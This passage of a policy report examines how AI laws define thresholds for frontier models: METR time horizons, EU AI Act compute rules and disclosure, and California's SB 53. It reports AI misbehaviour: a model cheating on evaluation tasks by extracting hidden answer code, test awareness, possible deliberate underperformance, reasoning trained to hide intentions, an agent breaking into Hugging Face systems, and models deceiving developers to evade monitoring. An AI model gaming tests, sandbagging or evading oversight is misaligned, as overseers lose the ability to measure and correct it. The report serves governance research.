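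METR compares AI agents with people who, like a new hire or a freelancer, do not know the project. Someone who had worked on it for years would often be much faster. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because they come with clear instructions and software can grade the results. In METR's research, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole.

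So a long time horizon does not show that a system is AGI under any of the definitions covered so far. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. But software engineering and machine learning are a large part of AI research, so the time horizon is more useful than the AGI score to a legislature concerned about AI that improves AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

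### An eight-hour threshold

Suppose a law requires a report once a model's time horizon reaches 8 hours, about one working day. The drafters must also state how reliably the model has to succeed. A simplified version of METR's curve shows why:

odds of success = 50% time horizon ÷ task length

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds of 4 mean four successes for every failure. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives:

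| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 10 minutes | 96 | 99% |

The model's horizon is 16 hours at 50% reliability but 4 hours at 80%. The developer must report if the law uses the 50% horizon, but not if it uses the 80% horizon, which is only half the threshold.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found about the same ratio in METR's early results, where the 80% horizon was roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours and its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes.

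The 50% horizon seems the better choice for disclosure. A developer can have a model attempt a research problem ten times and keep the attempt that works, as long as failures do little harm and are easy to recognize. Higher reliability matters more when a failure does damage or goes unnoticed. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

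A legislature might also want a series of thresholds, with stricter duties at each, but spacing them is difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

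### When the measurement changes but the model does not

Changing the tasks in a test can change whether a model meets a reporting threshold. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, which raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon from 138 minutes to 214 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Under a three-hour threshold, OpenAI would have had to report GPT-5 that month but not in December 2025, even though the model was the same. The expansion also lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%.

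Corrections can have the opposite effect. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but after it corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, its data gave about 12 hours. If a law had required a report at 13 hours, the developer would have reported unnecessarily. This would matter more if crossing the threshold brought heavier obligations than a report.

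Estimates for the best models are the least certain because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a METR staff member, cautions against taking the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally because there are few long tasks and the human times involve guesswork.

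A statute should state whether its threshold applies to the best estimate or to the upper end of the margin of error. METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729, so a threshold of 8 hours (480 minutes) would cover the model only if it applied to the upper end. The upper end is the more sensible choice for a disclosure law because a needless report usually does less harm than a missed one, though it would bring in some models clearly less capable than the drafters intended.

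### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the best systems can do nearly everything on it, so their scores no longer show how capable they are. METR's test was nearly saturated by spring 2026. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

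The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June went badly for a different reason. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
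|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. With an 8-hour threshold, the usual method would put the best estimate above 8 hours, but the true value could easily be below it. A company's lawyers could therefore dispute whether the threshold had been crossed, and they could cite METR's own doubts.

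METR now states on its website that AI capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR). Its list of time horizons has also become less complete. In October 2026, the list still had none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, according to Metavert.

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. Large AI companies could afford that. The bigger problem is that such a test would soon be out of date. METR estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the best models' horizons would grow from 12 hours to 32 hours in about six months.

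Saturation is less of a problem for a trigger than for a measure of progress. Even if METR cannot tell a 20-hour horizon from a 100-hour one, it may still be able to tell that both exceed 8 hours. But once every leading developer has passed the threshold, the regulator learns nothing more from the test about which is furthest ahead or how fast any of them is progressing.

### How developers and models can distort results

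Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their scores by training on questions very similar or identical to those in a test. They recommend rephrasing the questions or using new ones of the same kind. Under a disclosure law, inflated scores would mostly cause needless reports, and a developer that wanted to avoid reporting would try to lower its score instead.

A developer can easily get a low score by giving the model poor instructions, few tools or a small computation budget, and each of these choices may look innocent. Evaluators can also affect the result without meaning to lower it. When METR changed the software that runs its tests, o3's estimated horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, and the drop in its scores was statistically significant. METR tries to avoid underestimating models by using practice tasks to choose a suitable setup and by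 checking that the model had enough budget to finish. A developer testing its own model to see whether it must report has little incentive to be so careful.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the AGI score's definition also does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. A system might do excellent work when an expert gives it detailed instructions but poor work on its own. Drafters would need to specify which performance counts.

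Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. METR observed substantial awareness of being tested in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that knows it is being tested could in principle score low on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and judged it unlikely that the model had deliberately underperformed.

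That method depends on the written reasoning being honest. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol to make its reasoning look better, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. It also warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A test that finds few bad tendencies in a more capable model could therefore be harder to interpret than Sol's messy result.

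A developer can most easily avoid a bad result by not running the test or not letting anyone else run it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on its evaluations of models. METR worked with the developers on 12 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), whose weights anyone can download. METR can also test other companies' models after release, but its policy is to publish time horizons only for public models, and it does not promise to cover all the important ones. A company's best internal model, which a disclosure law would most need to cover, might never appear on the list.

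### Reducing the scope for gaming

Keeping test questions secret is the standard protection against training on the test. Burnell and colleagues recommend it, and METR runs its private tasks only through providers that agree not to retain the data. However, secrecy doesn't prevent deliberate underperformance, and it makes a legal threshold harder to challenge. A developer that faced a penalty because of a secret test would reasonably ask to see the questions, and a court might agree.

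Outside evaluators can deal with more of these problems if they have enough access and independence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that their review did not change its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

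A statute could remove that veto by letting the evaluator send its full conclusions to the regulator and publish a version without trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors define their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company has chosen. It also proposes that conclusions lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, which would cover the case of a developer adding powerful tools after the test. It finds that today's best practice reaches only the lowest of its four levels of assurance, and that the top two are not yet feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

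Using several indicators should reduce the number of dangerous models that a law misses. If each of three tests failed to detect a dangerous model 30% of the time, and the failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). In practice the failures would often be related, because a developer that wanted a low score could underprompt the model on every test, and a model that recognized one test might well recognize the others.

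METR could not get a firm time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded from these that the model was not significantly better at software and research than other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This was probably the best METR could do, but some of the evidence came from the company whose model it was assessing. A regulator would want at least one indicator that did not come from a test, such as records of how staff use the model. METR later examined this kind of internal evidence at Anthropic.

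A legislature could also require developers to report test results instead of using those results to decide who must report. Developers above some simpler threshold, such as one based on training compute, would have to let an outside evaluator run specified tests and then report the results, whether high or low. They would have no legal reason to keep a model's horizon just under 8 hours, because they would have to report it anyway. METR could also replace its tasks without changing which developers the law covers.

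## The EU AI Act: training compute and high-impact capabilities

Broadly, the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, uses training compute to identify the leading models and requires their developers to test them and report to the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, and finds that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

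The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It never mentions AGI, and its standard is much lower than any definition of AGI because it does not compare the model with people. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* summarizes guidelines from July 2025, under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. OpenAI's GPT-3 exceeded that compute threshold in 2020.

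### High-impact capabilities

The Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a group that includes any model with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, uses the same wording.

The standard is relative to the most advanced models, so the drafters did not have to decide what AGI is, and the definition cannot go out of date. But it does not measure how close any developer is to AGI. If every leading model became ten times more capable, the same models would meet the definition. Read literally, the definition may also cover only the best model, since the second-best does not match or exceed it.

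Article 51 of the EU AI Act says that evaluators should use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" to determine whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but it names no benchmark. A developer would struggle to tell from this alone whether its model qualified. The Act therefore presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

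### Calculating training compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

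6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold but only 36% of the 10^26 threshold in several US state laws. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a real model of about this size. The Austrian regulator RTR put its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital-Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

Recital 111 counts more than the main training run. It includes fine-tuning, the generation of synthetic training data and other work meant to improve the model before deployment. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well, seems to qualify too. This can matter for a model near the threshold. One with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the line. Suppose it then writes 2 trillion tokens of practice answers and learns from all of them. Writing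 takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and learning takes 6, so the extra compute is:

(2 + 6) × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is now 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption applies.

### Notification and rebuttal

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. According to a recital cited by Pinsent Masons, a law firm, developers should know before training ends because they have to plan the training and allocate the compute in advance. The 400-billion-parameter model above would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through its training, but its developer would already have known this from the training plan.

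With its notification, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The July 2025 guidelines require these arguments to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

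The right to rebut makes an over-inclusive threshold less of a problem. The invented video generator in the first section (model B) used 2 × 10^26 FLOP but could not do research. If it counted as general-purpose, its developer would have to notify the Commission, but could then try to show that the model was far behind the best ones. However, this gives the developer a reason to want low test scores, which are easy to get, as the previous section described. The Commission should probably be somewhat suspicious of a rebuttal based only on the developer's own tests.

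The rules are less clear for a model that the developer never intends to sell. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends them to models used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model used only to help build its successor could arguably fall outside both categories, however much compute its training took. That would be a serious omission in a law meant to track progress toward AGI.

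### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the seven criteria it must consider:

- the number of parameters
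- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a combination of substitutes such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its impact on the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
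- the number of registered end users

The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so the Commission has a lot of discretion. The evaluation criterion comes closest to what definitions of AGI are meant to capture. The last two criteria concern popularity, and could cover model D, the invented customer-service bot from the first section, if enough European companies used it. Considering popularity makes sense in a law about systemic risk, since a mediocre model can do widespread damage if everyone relies on it, but it would make less sense in a law about progress toward AGI.

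A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can only designate a model it knows about. A developer whose low-compute model matches the best ones must notify the Commission, because the duty depends on capabilities and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. But without an agreed benchmark, the developer can easily persuade itself that its model does not qualify. In 2026, 40 of the 140 staff at the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office cannot test every model, so it will probably depend on tips. It has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and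 companies that build products on someone else's model can formally complain about the model's developer.

### The case for compute

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that experts often consider compute a better proxy for capability than parameters or the amount of training data, partly because it tracks performance more closely and is harder to manipulate. For example, a developer could get the 400-billion-parameter model under a limit on parameters by halving its parameters and doubling its training data, but according to the formula, its training compute would still be 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

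Compute also leaves evidence outside the model. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips that could each perform 10^15 operations per second, and ran them at 40% of that speed on average. The training would take about 65 days:

3.6 × 10^25 ÷ (16,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 5.6 million seconds

If the developer reported only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, an inspector who knew how many chips it had used, and for how long, would notice that three quarters of the work was missing. To hide the gap, the developer would have to falsify not only its account of the model but also its records of chips, electricity and possibly cloud bills. Splitting the work between subsidiaries may not help. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reports that some firms try to obscure who the developer is in this way, but that the Act's test is who actually controls the work.

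At present the check is mostly theoretical. In November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned EU leaders in an open letter that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' compute and test results (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This is a fair criticism of enforcement, but it is not a reason to prefer another proxy, since test results are harder to verify than compute.

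### The case against compute

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that fixed compute thresholds have no strong technical basis, partly because developers can reach the same capability with less compute as training methods improve. For example, many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula for training compute. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time could train on 15 trillion tokens with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

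Distillation is a bigger problem. A developer trains a small model (the student) on the output of a large one (the teacher), and the student inherits much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters learns from them:

| Work | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Teacher writes the training data | 4 × 10^24 |
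| Student learns from it | 0.9 × 10^24 |
| Total | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| Total including the teacher's own training | 4.1 × 10^25 |

The student model is below the threshold unless the compute used to train its teacher counts. Recital 111 includes compute used to generate synthetic data but does not mention compute used to train the teacher. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the 2025 guidelines treat a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger one qualified. That settles whether the lower tier of duties applies to the student, but the stricter duties apply only to models with systemic risk.

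Reinforcement learning is easier to deal with, because the Act appears to count the compute used for it. But a developer may decide to do more reinforcement learning only after seeing that it works, so it may learn later, though still before release, that its model will cross the threshold.

Compute used to run a model does not count toward the threshold, although Maldonado notes that newer reasoning models use much of their compute at that stage. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote 10,000 tokens in answer to each of a billion questions a day, it would use 8 × 10^24 FLOP daily, and within five days it would have used more than its entire training did. A model that matched the best ones by reasoning for longer would still be subject to the stricter rules, but the presumption would not apply if its training compute had stayed below the threshold. The Commission would then have to rely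 on the developer to notify it, or identify and designate the model on its own.

These problems all lead the law to miss capable models. Maldonado also objects that thresholds meant for a handful of models will soon cover far too many. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so it will cover more. The rebuttal procedure could remove many of these models, but the Act describes rebuttals as exceptional, and dozens of rebuttals would take up much of the AI Office's time.

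Training compute still seems to be the best way to decide which developers to ask first. It doesn't measure what a model can do, and the Act is right not to treat it as conclusive in either direction. Maldonado would replace the compute threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which a US federal agency would develop and update. That would be closer to what legislators care about, but the agency would face the measurement problems described in the previous section, and developers would learn only after training whether the law applied to them. It might be better to use a low compute threshold for notification and then test capabilities to decide which developers have heavier duties.

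### Whether to move the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold, or add benchmarks, through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new statute. This makes the Act much easier to update than California's SB 1047 would have been. Commission guidance also raises the possibility of additional thresholds alongside the current one.

Better training methods let smaller training runs produce equally dangerous models, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. But there is also a case for raising it, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and those use more compute every year. The relative definition therefore supports dropping older models from the stricter tier even if they are no less dangerous than when they entered it.

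Political pressure has been to raise the threshold for "systemic" AI models. France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025, and in October its research arm published six studies on regulating general-purpose models, on subjects including compute, benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025).

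The Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 but put off work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it still had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect on July 27, 2026, left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

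A higher threshold would reduce disclosure. At 10^26 FLOP, Llama 3 405B and the 400-billion-parameter example would not trigger a notification. Neither would model C, the invented distilled model from the first section, which used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and could do an AI researcher's work. The Commission could avoid this by raising the threshold only for expensive duties such as outside testing, while still requiring a short notification at 10^25 FLOP.

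### What developers disclose, and to whom

The Act gives different recipients different information, and trade secrets have a different effect on each:

| Information | Recipient | Protection for trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Officials must keep it confidential |
| Information for building products on the model | Downstream developers | The original developer may withhold secrets |
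| Summary of training content | The public | The summary need not go into technical detail |
| Model Report under the Code of Practice | AI Office | Officials keep it confidential, and public summaries may omit secrets |

The technical documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model and gives the evaluation results. The Act's *Annex XI* sets out the minimum contents, including training compute. Developers must keep the documentation current but hand it over only when an authority asks. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk, so an open-source developer whose model crosses the compute threshold also loses this exemption.

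The European Commission's *Article 53* contains no trade secret exception to this duty. Instead, it requires officials to treat any secrets they receive under Article 78, which obliges them to protect confidential information, ask only for data they strictly need and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer can therefore tell the AI Office that a training method is secret but cannot refuse to describe it for that reason.

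Downstream developers are in a weaker position. The European Commission's *Annex XII* entitles them to the model's architecture, parameter count and information about its training data, among other things. But Article 53 makes this entitlement subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. Many companies treat the size of their best models as secret, and anyone who knew both a model's size and its number of training tokens could estimate its training compute. The Act doesn't specify which rule prevails when a required item is also a trade secret, so the Commission or a court will probably have to decide.

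Developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the Commission's template. The template requires an overview of the data and a list of the main collections, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. Under Recital 107, the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed, which leaves developers room to protect trade secrets. The summary is more useful to copyright holders than to anyone measuring progress toward AGI, because a list of data sources shows little about what the model can do. The public may learn more from the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish, though the Commission must respect trade secrets there too.

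The Model Report is the most useful of these documents for tracking progress. It comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, usually by the time of release. The report describes the model's capabilities, how the developer has used it (including to develop other models), the risks the developer found and why it considers them acceptable. The developer publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

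Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not, and X signed only the safety and security chapter (Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It still has to assess its risks, but it can present the results differently, which makes them harder to compare with other companies' reports.

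### Checking a claim of secrecy

Oxford Law Blogs warns that claims of trade secrecy can make the Act harder to enforce. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, addresses this by setting out procedures for evaluations and fines. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the European Commission may ask a company to justify its secrecy claim for each document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not secret.

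The Commission can disclose even a genuine secret if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure. It must first tell the company and give it a week to object. It can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before releasing the information. This is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves the company little time to go to court.

To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the developer cannot watch the tests and learn how to pass them. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluations, and must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must protect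 secrets under Article 78, as officials do. The developer has no right to approve the experts' conclusions, a right OpenAI had in its agreement with METR.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information and access, order safety measures, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. The Commission says it still prefers informal talks and will use these powers when talks are not enough.

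The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The duty to publish these summaries, the simplest disclosure in the Act, had taken effect a year earlier, and many companies had apparently ignored it.

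In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk's summary of reporting by the news site Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody could have predicted that kind of event from a report on training compute.

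The AI Office has also started to follow the automation of AI research. At a meeting of the Act's advisory forum on November 16, it presented recent developments in capabilities, incidents and automated AI R&D. Neither the compute threshold nor Annex XIII explicitly covers such automation. However, a Model Report could reveal some of it, and the Commission could consider it when judging a model's autonomy.

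## California, New York and Illinois: compute, revenue and permitted redactions

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires large AI developers to publish safety documents and report to the state. All three laws use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. This threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. They also had to describe how they protected the model, say who owned its weights and report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

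The order used 10^26 only as a stopgap until the Commerce Department set better technical conditions. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a threshold a thousand times lower. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the department had replaced the number or any company had released a model that exceeded it. State legislators then wrote the stopgap into statutes, which are much harder to change than an executive order.

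### Who must report under SB 53

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and its reporting duties began in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" (one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Unlike the EU's rules, the law does not mention compute used to generate training data.

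Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies under common control.

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. In the invented examples from the first section, the maker of the general assistant (model A) has $20 billion in revenue and would have all of these duties. The maker of the video generator (model B) used enough compute but has only $50 million in revenue. If its model counts as a foundation model, it would have to publish a "transparency report" when it releases the model. The report's seven items include the model's languages, its intended uses and the address of the website on which the report appears, but none shows how capable the model is.

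Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the fines in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers.

### What large developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", the statute's name for a safety framework. The framework covers ten subjects, such as how the company secures unreleased model weights and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also describe the thresholds the company uses to identify models that could pose a "catastrophic risk".

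SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

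California lets a company set its own thresholds but can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The company can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose model was about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, keep using the model and explain the change up to 30 days later.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, its transparency report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of any outside evaluators. This duty begins only when the developer makes the model available to someone else, so a model that stays in-house does not need a public report. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data.

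SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it to write code and run experiments, and releases it in August. The state might receive summaries in April and July, but the public would learn nothing from the company until August.

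This is probably the most useful provision in the law for tracking progress, and it applies to models in internal use even if customers can also buy them. But the statute does not say how often the company must assess its models or what it must measure, and the company can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state. Because the summaries are about catastrophic risk, one could also be complete without mentioning how much of the company's research the model does. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis, amendments moved these assessments from public disclosure to confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

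### When a model deceives its developer

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
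- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Deception is the only one of these triggers that a developer must report before anyone has come to harm. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, which is sensible because a developer could otherwise avoid reports by not running such tests. This trigger is also the most closely tied to capability, because a model needs some skill to deceive its developer. But the developer has to notice the deception and then judge whether it increased catastrophic risk, so the better a model is at deceiving its developer, the less likely the state is to receive a report.

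The other three kinds of incident have high thresholds. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not be a critical safety incident if it injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion, unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

### The redaction rule

Under SB 53, a developer may redact the documents it publishes when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

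Suppose a company originally wrote in its framework that it would restrict any model that completed 60% of the company's internal research tasks without help. The published version might replace "60%" with a black bar and a note: "We removed a number that is a trade secret, because competitors could use it to estimate our progress." Readers would learn that a threshold exists, but not how high it is. SB 53 does not define a trade secret, but the number would probably qualify as one under the usual tests. If the note itself revealed too much, the company could make it vaguer.

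This rule is better than silent omission, because a journalist or legislator can see where the gaps are and ask about them. Its main weakness is that nobody is responsible for checking whether a redaction was necessary. SB 53 gives the state no routine way to demand the full version. The attorney general could sue on the grounds that the published document did not comply and seek the original as evidence, which is presumably why the company must keep it. The European Commission, by contrast, can ask a company to justify each redaction when a fine is possible.

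SB 53 lets companies redact only the documents they publish. It has no similar rule for incident reports or quarterly summaries, which California exempts from public records requests. Officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets before passing incident reports to other parts of government. The state should therefore get information that the public does not, but because companies write their own summaries, they can leave out a great deal without redacting anything.

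### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final amendment to March 27, 2026. The amendment replaced most of the original text with language close to California's and postponed the law's effective date to January 1, 2027.

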